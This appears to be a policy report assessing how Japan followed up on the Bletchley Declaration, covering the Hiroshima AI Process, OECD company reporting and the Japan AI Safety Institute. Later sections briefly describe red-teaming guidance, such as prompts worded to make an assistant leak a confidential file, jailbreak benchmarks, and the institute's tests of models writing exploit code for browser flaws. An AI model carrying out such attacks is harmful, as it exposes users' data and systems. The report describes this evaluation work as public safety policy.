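# Japan's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration and its follow-through

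## What the Bletchley Declaration asked of Japan

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding statement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries, including Japan, and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government convened the summit, and ministers and heads of government attended alongside company executives, academics and people from civil society. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150.

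The UK government had set out its reasons beforehand in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public. The organisers argued that models many times more powerful might soon appear, and that even the people building them found their capabilities hard to predict. They wanted the summit to concentrate on misuse, such as an AI system helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems meant to follow human values and intentions. They thought existing international and domestic processes were better placed to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation. They presented the summit as a complement to such efforts, including the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had launched that May under Japan's presidency.

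### What kind of commitment it is

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of "the countries represented", which includes Japan, but it has no signatures. In the UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described an agreement "signed by attendees from across the globe". The same press release lists Japan among the "countries endorsing the Declaration", which is more accurate because Japan's government agreed to the text without signing it.

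The declaration also has no deadlines. Its only future date is in the closing line, where the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024. It has no provisions on ratification, reporting or disputes, and no statement of its legal status.

Many non-binding instruments include a sentence saying that they are not binding, but leaving it out does not turn a political text into a treaty. The Council of Europe's *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* reproduces such a sentence from an arrangement between Britain and Rwanda: "This Arrangement will not be binding in International law." The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on this question, and Fife (2026) presented its provisional conclusions in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The test is whether the participants intended to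 bind themselves. If they have not stated their intention, lawyers look at the other evidence as a whole, case by case. Some members of the commission added that nobody should infer a binding agreement merely from a missing disclaimer.

On that approach, the declaration seems clearly non-binding. The governments "affirm", "resolve", "recognise" and "encourage", but the word "shall", the usual verb for treaty obligations, does not appear. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it "a statement of intent" in the center's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. Japan therefore took on no legal duty that it could breach, but its later conduct can still be compared with the wording it endorsed.

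### From frontier AI to a two-part agenda

The declaration opens with the benefits of AI and the risks it already poses in areas such as housing, employment and justice. The governments affirm that fairness, privacy, bias and transparency need urgent attention, but most of what they resolve to do concerns the narrower category of "frontier" AI.

The declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrow systems, which are designed for a specific task, if their capabilities could cause comparable harm. CSIS's Frank gives the example of specialised scientific models that could formulate dangerous pathogens.

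The definition had critics before the summit began. Four AI companies had jointly used a similar one in July 2023, covering only models that *exceed* the most advanced existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, dismissed "frontier model" as an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. The declaration's "match or exceed" partly answers this complaint, since it covers the best models already on the market. But the threshold may still move, because "today's" could mean November 2023, in which case many later models qualify, or the day the text is read. The second reading fits better with the governments' promise to keep up their understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", and it would require them to keep reassessing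 which models qualify.

The declaration became well known for its warning of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of these models. The governments are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and they attribute the risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do. The warning commits them to this view of the problem but not to any specific measure. They also call it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and the possible remedies. A country could follow the declaration's early paragraphs by doing excellent work on privacy and bias and still have done nothing about these risks.

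The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, gives companies and others who develop frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The passage requires only encouragement from governments, so Japan did not promise to compel any company to test a model or publish a safety plan.

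What governments themselves would do comes in an agenda with two parts. They would identify the risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Each country would also build its own "risk-based policies" to ensure safety in the face of those risks. The declaration spells out some of what such policies include:

- more transparency from private developers of frontier AI
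- suitable evaluation metrics, meaning ways to measure what a model can do and how dangerous it is
- tools for safety testing
- public sector capability and scientific research

In support of both parts the governments resolved to back an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

The Declaration's scientific half took concrete form within a day, when the countries represented agreed on 2 November to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), it would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes an advisory panel of nominees from the 30 nations invited to the summit, the United Nations and the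 EU, who would also promote the findings in their own countries. Supporting the report therefore required little of Japan, and its participation was easy to check.

The policy half is harder to judge, because the governments surrounded it with qualifiers.

### The room left for national choice

The governments use "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times in the declaration and refer twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance and regulation that makes the most of AI's benefits while taking account of its risks. They say only that countries "could" sort AI systems into categories of risk. They also note the relevance of "common principles and codes of conduct", and point four times to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" as the place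 for cooperation.

The declaration suited Japan's government, which preferred guidance to legislation and could endorse every paragraph without planning new laws. Two days before the declaration appeared, G7 leaders had welcomed the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that Japan had steered through the group. The declaration's references to codes of conduct and existing initiatives cover both that code and the process that produced it.

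The declaration left out the stronger proposals made at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's summary as chair, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course. Others raised the principle that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, at least in some circumstances, or proposed that governments test models early in training. The participants put these ideas off to later summits, so it would be unfair to hold Japan to them on the basis of the declaration.

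Still, the qualifiers apply mostly to how a country makes policy. Its approach may differ from its neighbour's, and it may collaborate where it sees fit. But the commitment to build risk-based policies "to ensure safety" is not qualified by "where appropriate". A country with no policy on frontier risks would struggle to justify that by citing "national circumstances", and a policy that only promoted AI would not meet the commitment either.

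The form of a measure, whether law or guideline, reveals less than one might expect about whether a country acted in line with the declaration. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than binding legislation, but carries no penalty for organisations that ignore it. A government's ability to carry out its commitments depends on the mandates and budgets of its institutions. Assessing Japan's follow-through therefore requires examining who is responsible for testing models and what funding and access they have.

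### The safety testing statement

On the summit's second day, a smaller group reached a more specific agreement. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before, was not among them. The UK government published the agreement as *Safety Testing* (2023), and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described it as non-binding, like the declaration.

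The safety testing statement is a chair's statement, in which Britain reports what the participants acknowledged and planned, so it is somewhat weaker evidence of Japan's own position than the declaration, where the governments speak as "we". But it is much clearer about who does what. The declaration lists testing tools and public sector capability as agenda items, while in the safety testing statement governments plan to invest in their own capacity to test models and do other safety research, though only "depending on their circumstances".

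Governments also recognise an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models that companies develop within their borders. Someone other than the developer should test each model, before and after deployment, for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety or cause significant harm to society. Governments would then plan to share the results with other countries where the model will be used, if they can do so safely. They would also work towards common testing methods and, in due course, common standards, and explore staff exchanges.

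The UK government described the agreement in stronger terms than the statement did, saying that participants had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. A government could satisfy the statement by ensuring that a competent outside body ran the tests under the country's existing laws. The statement's wording is the fairer standard for judging Japan because the statement sets out the agreement itself.

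None of the ten AI companies that joined the statement is Japanese. The passage on external evaluation concerns models "developed within their countries", so it would apply to little in Japan unless a Japanese developer reached the frontier. More immediately, Japan was a country where foreign companies deploy their models. Under the statement, the governments of such countries remain responsible for protecting citizens from serious risks and are the natural recipients of other countries' test results.

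Japan still needs to invest in testing, because a government without its own specialists will struggle to tell whether the tests in an evaluation report from abroad were any good, or whether they covered dangers that matter locally. The plan to build public capability therefore applies to Japan no matter who makes the models. Of everything in the two texts, this plan is probably the best single measure of whether Japan took them seriously.

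### A checklist

Neither text requires a government to pass a law. Nor does either require it to found an AI safety institute, although Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, count the creation of such institutes among the early achievements of the summits. Japan launched its own, J-AISI, in February 2024, and an institute of this kind is one way to do several of the things below. A government that meant what it endorsed at Bletchley Park would:

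1. **Contribute to the shared science.** It would support the international report, take part in research on frontier AI safety, and keep doing so as models improve.
2. **Have a risk-based policy that reaches frontier AI.** The policy could be voluntary, but it would have to deal with misuse and loss of control as well as everyday harms such as bias.
3. **Press developers for transparency** about how they measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities.
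4. **Pay for public testing capability:** specialist staff, evaluation metrics, testing tools and a budget to sustain them.
5. **See that frontier models developed at home get external evaluation,** before and after deployment.
6. **Share results and methods** with other governments, and work towards common standards for testing.
7. **Keep up the international cooperation** on frontier risks, through later summits or existing forums, and help bring in more countries.

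## Japan's part in the summit and the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan came to Bletchley Park with its own international AI agreement to promote, which it had developed through the Hiroshima AI Process. Much of Japan's later work on the declaration's themes grew out of that process, so the date of each step matters in judging what the declaration caused.

### From the Hiroshima summit to a policy framework

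On 30 April 2023 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, agreed that they needed a forum on generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Three weeks later, at their summit in Hiroshima, the leaders told ministers to set one up before the end of the year. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), an overview of the process by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists topics the leaders suggested, including intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and the responsible use of the technology. The ministers were to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, an international expert body.

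Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told a UN-sponsored conference in Kyoto in October 2023 that he had proposed the Hiroshima AI Process himself (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023). Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) reports that he put one of his special advisers, Hideki Murai, in charge of a team drawn from several ministries.

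The G7 started with rules for AI developers, which Kishida described as the urgent part of the work. On 30 October, the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and the Hiroshima code of conduct, which covers the same ground in more detail. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to the code. They also told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework and a work plan by the end of the year, and said they looked forward to the British summit.

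Ministers agreed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it on 6 December. It has four parts:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI that G7 members consider most important
- the guiding principles, in one version for developers and another for everyone involved with AI
- the code of conduct for developers
- joint projects, particularly research on countering disinformation

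The ministers wrote the version for everyone by adding a twelfth principle to the eleven for developers. It covers helping users to recognise risks such as disinformation and to report vulnerabilities. In the work plan, they promised to seek support from more countries and companies and to introduce a tool for monitoring whether companies follow the code.

The *Diplomatic Bluebook 2024* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the result as the first comprehensive set of "rules on AI to be followed by the relevant actors". "Rules" is too strong a word, since the guidance is voluntary.

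### What the code asks of developers

The code has eleven actions, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, lists in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. They run from assessing risks to protecting personal data and intellectual property. Four of them give a fair idea of the whole. Developers should:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before they release it
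- publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate
- share information and report incidents to other companies, governments, civil society and researchers
- develop watermarks or other techniques that let people recognise AI-generated content

The first two are close to what the governments at Bletchley encouraged developers to do about testing and openness. Japan therefore had something specific it could cite, the code, when it endorsed the declaration.

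The actions are still broad. In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, calls it "a great achievement" to have included some specifics while building an international consensus. The same article explains that the drafters kept the wording fairly abstract so that people with different perspectives could agree on it. As a result, two companies can both claim to follow the code while doing very different amounts of testing. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* finds that the code aligns closely with existing policies in all the G7 countries, which helps explain how the group finished it in five months and suggests that no member had to change its policies very much.

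### What Japan did at Bletchley

Kishida joined the leaders' session on 2 November by video link. The Japan Times reported that he referred to the G7 statement of 30 October and announced that the policy framework and work plan would follow by the end of the year. Little of this was new, since the G7 leaders had publicly ordered both documents three days earlier. According to the Government of Japan's article, he also wanted to work closely with efforts like the summit to create rules that would benefit the whole international community.

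Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gave the clearest sign of how the government saw the session in a short paper of 7 November, *「広島ＡＩプロセスに関するＧ７首脳声明」の発出* (2023). The paper is about the G7 statement and mentions Bletchley only in a note at the end, where the ministries write that the prime minister spoke about the Hiroshima AI Process at the summit "as part of outreach".

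Takuo Komori, parliamentary vice-minister for internal affairs and communications, represented Japan at the ministerial meeting. He held a junior post, below the minister and the state minister. The agenda covered frontier AI risks, future cooperation and the opportunities of AI. Komori's reported contribution concerned the opportunities. He described Japan's efforts to overcome language barriers with VoiceTra, a translation app developed by a national research institute. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023), the source for this account, lists no other Japanese official at the summit and no Japanese company except Sony among the main participants.

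Komori also held bilateral talks with ministers from Britain, Italy and Australia and with Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace. The subjects included the next steps for the Hiroshima AI Process. The meeting with Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister, had a practical use because Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency and would have to continue the process.

Going by the official accounts, neither man mentioned dangerous capabilities, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. It would be unfair to conclude from this that Japan had no interest in them.

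By its own government's account, Japan's contribution to the discussion was mostly about a separate agreement, the Hiroshima AI Process. The accounts are brief, and the ministries that wrote them were running that process and had reason to emphasize it. Japan also endorsed the declaration and joined the safety testing statement, which matter more than a few minutes of remarks.

### How the two tracks fit together

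The Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley Declaration differ most obviously in who took part. The G7 countries are allies, and in their October statement the leaders could call "the rule of law and democratic values" shared principles. At Bletchley, the same governments needed wording that China and Saudi Arabia would also accept.

The code and the declaration also have different audiences. The code is for companies and other organisations that build advanced AI, while the declaration is mainly about what governments will do. The declaration therefore has little detail on what a responsible developer does, and the code does not commit any government to hiring specialists or building testing tools. Japan could have promoted the code energetically without its government employing anyone able to test a model.

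The Hiroshima Process and the Bletchley summit emphasized different risks. In his Kyoto speech, Kishida singled out sophisticated fake images and disinformation that cause social disruption. Asia News Network reported that "false information and manipulation of public opinion" topped G7 members' concerns in a Japanese government survey on generative AI. The first roundtable at Bletchley dealt with misuse of frontier AI, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). But the declaration also covers disinformation, and the code's actions include safety research and strong security controls, so a company that fully followed the code would do some of what the governments at Bletchley wanted from developers.

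Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo professor who directs the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, was unimpressed by the summit. "Not much came out of it," Suzuki (2023) said at the World Policy Conference on 4 November, calling the outcome "a very general setting out of AI regulation". He thought more highly of the executive order that US President Joe Biden had just issued, which was more detailed and required companies to give the authorities test results.

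Suzuki was right if the Bletchley Declaration is judged as regulation, since it regulates nobody. But he also worried that a Chinese initiative on AI governance, launched that October, might lead to confrontation between G7 and Chinese rules "based on different values". The declaration was of some use against that danger, because China had endorsed the same description of frontier risks as Japan and the United States only three days before he spoke. The Hiroshima AI Process had produced nothing comparable.

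Japan's government has treated the AI summits and the Hiroshima AI Process as complementary. In December 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed the British summit and looked forward to the next ones, in South Korea and France. Kishida described the two tracks as complementary in his message to the Seoul summit, *AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session* (Kishida, 2024). In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 (Japanese text in Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024, *安全、革新的で包摂的なＡＩのためのソウル宣言*), eleven participants promised to keep supporting the use of the Hiroshima code. The same eleven had joined the safety testing statement at Bletchley.

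The summits seem to have helped the Hiroshima Process more than it helped them, as Japan used them to win support for the code. There is little sign that Bletchley changed the Hiroshima documents. Ministers completed the framework a month after the summit without changing the wording of the October principles for developers.

### The Friends Group

Japan then took the process beyond the G7. On 2 May 2024, at an OECD ministerial meeting, Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. *Side Event on Generative AI at the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting (Summary)* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2024) describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined online and praised the code.

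The group's membership has grown steadily, reaching 66 countries and regions by March 2026, when it met in Tokyo, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026). A further 38 companies and other organisations belonged to an associated Partners' Community. About half the member governments took part in the meeting, and nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank. A Japanese vice-minister later told a UN meeting on AI governance that the group had about 70 members (Onishi, in *ＡＩガバナンスに関するグローバル・ダイアログ 大西政務官ステートメント*).

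This contributes to one of the declaration's aims, bringing more countries into cooperation on AI. However, joining requires very little of a government, and the group's activities are only loosely connected with frontier risks. At the Tokyo meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan of voluntary projects, including workshops on company reporting, a study of how different countries' governance frameworks fit together, and training courses that Japan runs with the World Bank. Only one of the individual projects, a workshop on modelling large-scale risks to society, is explicitly about frontier AI. SaferAI, a European non-profit, offered to hold it.

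### Company reports

The monitoring tool in the December 2023 work plan is more relevant to what Japan endorsed at Bletchley, because it encourages developers to be open about how they handle risk. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop the tool. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft that summer, and the final version opened in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that companies answer a common set of questions based on the code's eleven actions, on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Anyone can read the answers online.

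In May 2026 the OECD replaced the questionnaire with a simpler version 2.0. The OECD (2026) wanted more small companies to take part. The new version has different questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI, and it also takes account of AI agents.

Participation has risen since then. At the end of November 2026, the OECD list included 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. Japanese companies filed nine of the 2025 reports, more than companies from any other country, and eight of the 2026 reports, among them NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Rakuten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years.

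The newer reports come from a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator as well as from AI developers, so the higher total does not necessarily mean more openness about frontier models. No Chinese developer is on the list. Of the 50 or more organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0, only about 20 had a 2026 report on the list. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, two Japanese companies that build their own language models, had both pledged, but their latest reports dated from April 2025. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report at least every 12 months, and those that do not may lose their listing.

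A more serious weakness is that OECD staff do not assess the substance of the answers. They confirm only that a company has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD may remove a company whose conduct does not match its report, but without routine checks, somebody else would have to discover the mismatch. The OECD also warns that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. In June 2025, CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability but urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

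In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, Ayako Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised Japan's government, argues for patience. She writes that summit declarations "alone rarely translate into durable cooperation", whereas years of questionnaires, meetings and reports have given the participants a shared vocabulary and practices they can compare. The continued reporting by several leading developers supports her view, but it is evidence of participation and does not show whether the code has led any company to test its models more thoroughly.

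## The Japan AI Safety Institute

J-AISI is the Japanese government's specialist AI safety body, so its record is the best evidence of whether Japan built the public testing capability that governments discussed at Bletchley Park. It spent most of its first two years writing guidance for businesses. In October 2026 it published its own tests of how well several AI models already on the market could write attack code. It does not appear to have tested a frontier model before its release.

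### Why Japan founded it

In December 2023 the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) urgently recommended that Japan create a body for AI safety. Kishida announced one at the government's AI Strategy Council on 21 December, aiming to open it in January. It opened inside IPA on 14 February 2024. Its director, Akiko Murakami, had worked at IBM's research laboratory in Japan and then at the insurer Sompo, where she is still an executive. She runs J-AISI part-time, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026).

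Official accounts differ on why the institute was created. The economy ministry's press release, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), cites "growing international interests" in AI safety. An early slide deck, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (Japan AI Safety Institute), lists the British summit between the Hiroshima code of conduct and Kishida's announcement. In August 2025 the institute wrote that its creation followed "the Hiroshima AI Process and the UK-hosted AI Safety Summit" (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). By July 2026 that sentence mentioned only the Hiroshima AI Process (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

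The Cabinet Office (内閣府), which coordinates Japan's AI policy, gave the summit more credit in April 2026. It wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) that the summit prompted discussion of how to put AI safety into practice, that Britain and the United States then founded institutes, and that Japan set up its own on Kishida's instructions.

This account fits the dates best. Kishida announced the institute seven weeks after the Bletchley summit, and J-AISI's founding tasks include working with its British and American counterparts. Neither the Hiroshima documents nor the Bletchley Declaration called for a government testing body. The summit still probably explains when Japan acted and the form it chose, though the example of the British and American institutes may have mattered more than the declaration's wording.

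### How it works

The economy ministry gave J-AISI three tasks at the launch:

- research criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety
- examine how to carry out such evaluations
- work with similar institutes abroad

The list did not include testing models, and according to the early slide deck, J-AISI "is not an R&D organization". The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a company to submit a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

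A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy for J-AISI, and a steering committee under Murakami oversees its projects. The secretariat is housed in IPA, which some 2026 documents call the Innovation Platform Agency in English. Nine ministries and agencies took part at the launch, including the police and the defence ministry. The health, agriculture and transport ministries have since joined. Four national research institutes also advise J-AISI and do joint research with it: RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology.

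This arrangement gives a small office access to much of the government and to researchers it could not afford to hire, but it also slows the office down. The Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), calls the institute a "virtual organization" whose members have different rules on handling information. It adds that many layers of governance make it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly", and that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit.

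### Staff and money

J-AISI had about 30 people at the end of 2025 and 31 in April 2026, including some who also held posts at IPA or RIKEN. The Cabinet Office compared it with its British and American counterparts:

| | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31 | more than 200, about 90 of them specialists (September 2025) | about 30 (2024) |
| Staff target | 60, then 100, eventually about 200 | 300 | 80 |
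| Funding | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million, or about ¥20 billion (initial budget) | $10 million, or about ¥1.5 billion (2024) |

The budgets cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The American staff figure is also old, and J-AISI's annual report gives a figure of about 60. By either figure, Britain had far more staff.

On 19 December 2025, an LDP committee called for J-AISI to expand to 60 staff as a first step, with pay above civil service levels. It also wanted foreign developers to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before release. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for about 200 staff, as in Britain. The government's AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved four days later, promised to roughly double the staff immediately.

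The Cabinet Office's timetable is slower than Takaichi's instruction suggests. J-AISI is due to reach 60 people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, but the timetable gives no date for reaching 200. In April the government was still arranging for ministries to lend 13 officials, most of them for administration, industry guidelines and security work.

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, about 23 times the amount in the previous year's supplementary budget. Some of it pays for research on robot safety and for tools to check AI output in Japanese. Only part is for frontier models, and the Cabinet Office describes that part as a study to prepare for pre-release evaluation, including work towards a dedicated test facility. A supplementary budget is a poor basis for hiring permanent specialists, and in April the government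 had not yet decided how to give J-AISI steady funding.

### Guides for companies

J-AISI defines AI safety broadly, to include physical, psychological and economic harm to society, along with fairness, privacy, security and transparency. This definition is closer to the declaration's opening paragraphs on everyday harms than to its warning about catastrophic ones.

J-AISI published its two main guides in September 2024 to help companies examine their own systems. The Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety sets out what to check, who should check it and at what stage, with examples of risks and evaluation items. In March 2025 J-AISI added material on multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text.

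The second guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The 2025 edition follows an actual exercise on an AI system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The testers first describe what could go wrong, then work out how an attacker might cause it, try the attacks and write up the results. With a company's internal assistant, for instance, the risk might be that someone obtains a confidential file, and the attack might be a question worded to make the assistant quote from it.

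Companies without specialist knowledge found it hard to turn this advice into tests, so in September 2025 J-AISI released a free tool with ready-made test data based on the two guides. According to the Cabinet Office, contractors including NEC built the tool and J-AISI published it under its own name.

J-AISI is also developing shared benchmarks for generative AI used in Japan, in a project called JAI-Trust. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that nearly 500 people attended a project event in May 2026. Eight groups are working on:

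- bias
- harm from conversations with AI
- false information
- risks specific to particular fields
- jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards
- leaks of information
- AI agents
- security

The last four would also matter for frontier models. None of the groups is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control, although under the Cabinet Office's plan, J-AISI would evaluate whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

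All this is useful to a hospital or a bank that wants to use AI safely, and it satisfies the founding tasks. It falls short of the testing capability discussed at Bletchley, as the Cabinet Office acknowledged in an April 2026 assessment. The office wrote that J-AISI lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and did not analyse models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. It added that J-AISI had ended up producing only guides for companies because it was short of people and money.

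### Joint tests with other institutes

J-AISI's international work is closer to what Japan endorsed in the Bletchley Declaration, which included support for an international research network. In November 2024, a network of government institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

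In the network's joint exercises, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. If two competent teams get different results, the test may be the cause rather than the model, and governments need to know this before they rely on each other's findings. The second exercise covered evaluation in different languages, which matters to Japan because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese. The National Institute of Informatics prepared Japanese test data, which J-AISI supplied to other countries.

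The members published reports on the second and third exercises in July 2025. The Cabinet Office says that Japan led the network's work on joint testing, which would be a substantial role for an office of 30 people. The exercises mainly improved testing methods, so they could not replace a decision on whether a particular model was safe to release.

J-AISI has started to work more closely with South Korea's institute. Thirty researchers and engineers attended the two institutes' first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. On the first day, the Korean institute presented its policy research and model evaluations, and J-AISI presented its projects in areas such as healthcare and robotics. The second day covered JAI-Trust, evaluation across languages and cultures, and Korean work on red teaming multimodal models. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that the institutes announced no agreement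 and no plan for joint work. Still, both have to test models in languages other than English, and J-AISI's earlier partnerships had centred on British and American institutions.

### Agreements with developers

J-AISI has signed memorandums of cooperation with two leading American developers. The first was with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in Tokyo to meet Takaichi and open the company's first office in the region (Anthropic, *Opening our Tokyo office*). J-AISI's summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), describes an exchange of information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The Cabinet Office adds that the two sides would develop evaluation tools and benchmarks.

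The agreement with OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026 and is worded more tentatively. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), the agreement aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity.

Neither summary mentions access to unreleased models, whereas the Cabinet Office says in its comparison that the American institute has pre-release testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the British one has privileged access to the top models. The memorandums may still prove useful, because the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to evaluate new products from companies that have signed them, but in April 2026 this was still a plan.

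### The first tests of its own

By October, J-AISI could do more than the Cabinet Office had described in April. It had merged its six teams into three, including one for evaluation and research. On 2 October it published a comparison of how well models write code that exploits software flaws. J-AISI examined open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and concluded that advanced skill at writing such code had spread to them only to a limited extent.

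Four weeks later it had to revise that conclusion. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes how J-AISI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The test used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model had up to 300 exchanges to write attack code and submit it to a program that ran it and graded the result. A score of 16 meant that the model could run any code inside the test program.

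At first GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. J-AISI's staff checked the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the grading program, so it could not score. They changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then ran both models again:

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks reaching the most advanced level |
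|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

The corrected score is close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.7. The American institute reported about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while J-AISI allowed only one.

J-AISI evidently now has at least a few specialists who can distinguish a weak model from a badly configured test. A less careful team might have published the 0.61 figure, which would have been falsely reassuring.

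J-AISI spelled out the limits of the result. The code ran against V8 alone, without the other protections in a real browser. The flaws were public, so the model may have learned about them in training, and the test did not measure whether it could find new ones. J-AISI also tested for only one kind of danger, and it published the result more than two months after the model became available for anyone to download.

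### Measured against the safety testing statement

Japan has done more on common testing methods than on any other plan in the safety testing statement. It took part in the joint exercises, and J-AISI helped write international technical standards. Japan published the October results, so other governments can use them. It was slow to invest in testing capacity; the first large sum came two years after the summit.

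External evaluation is the weakest area because J-AISI has mainly given Japanese developers guides and tools for testing their own systems.

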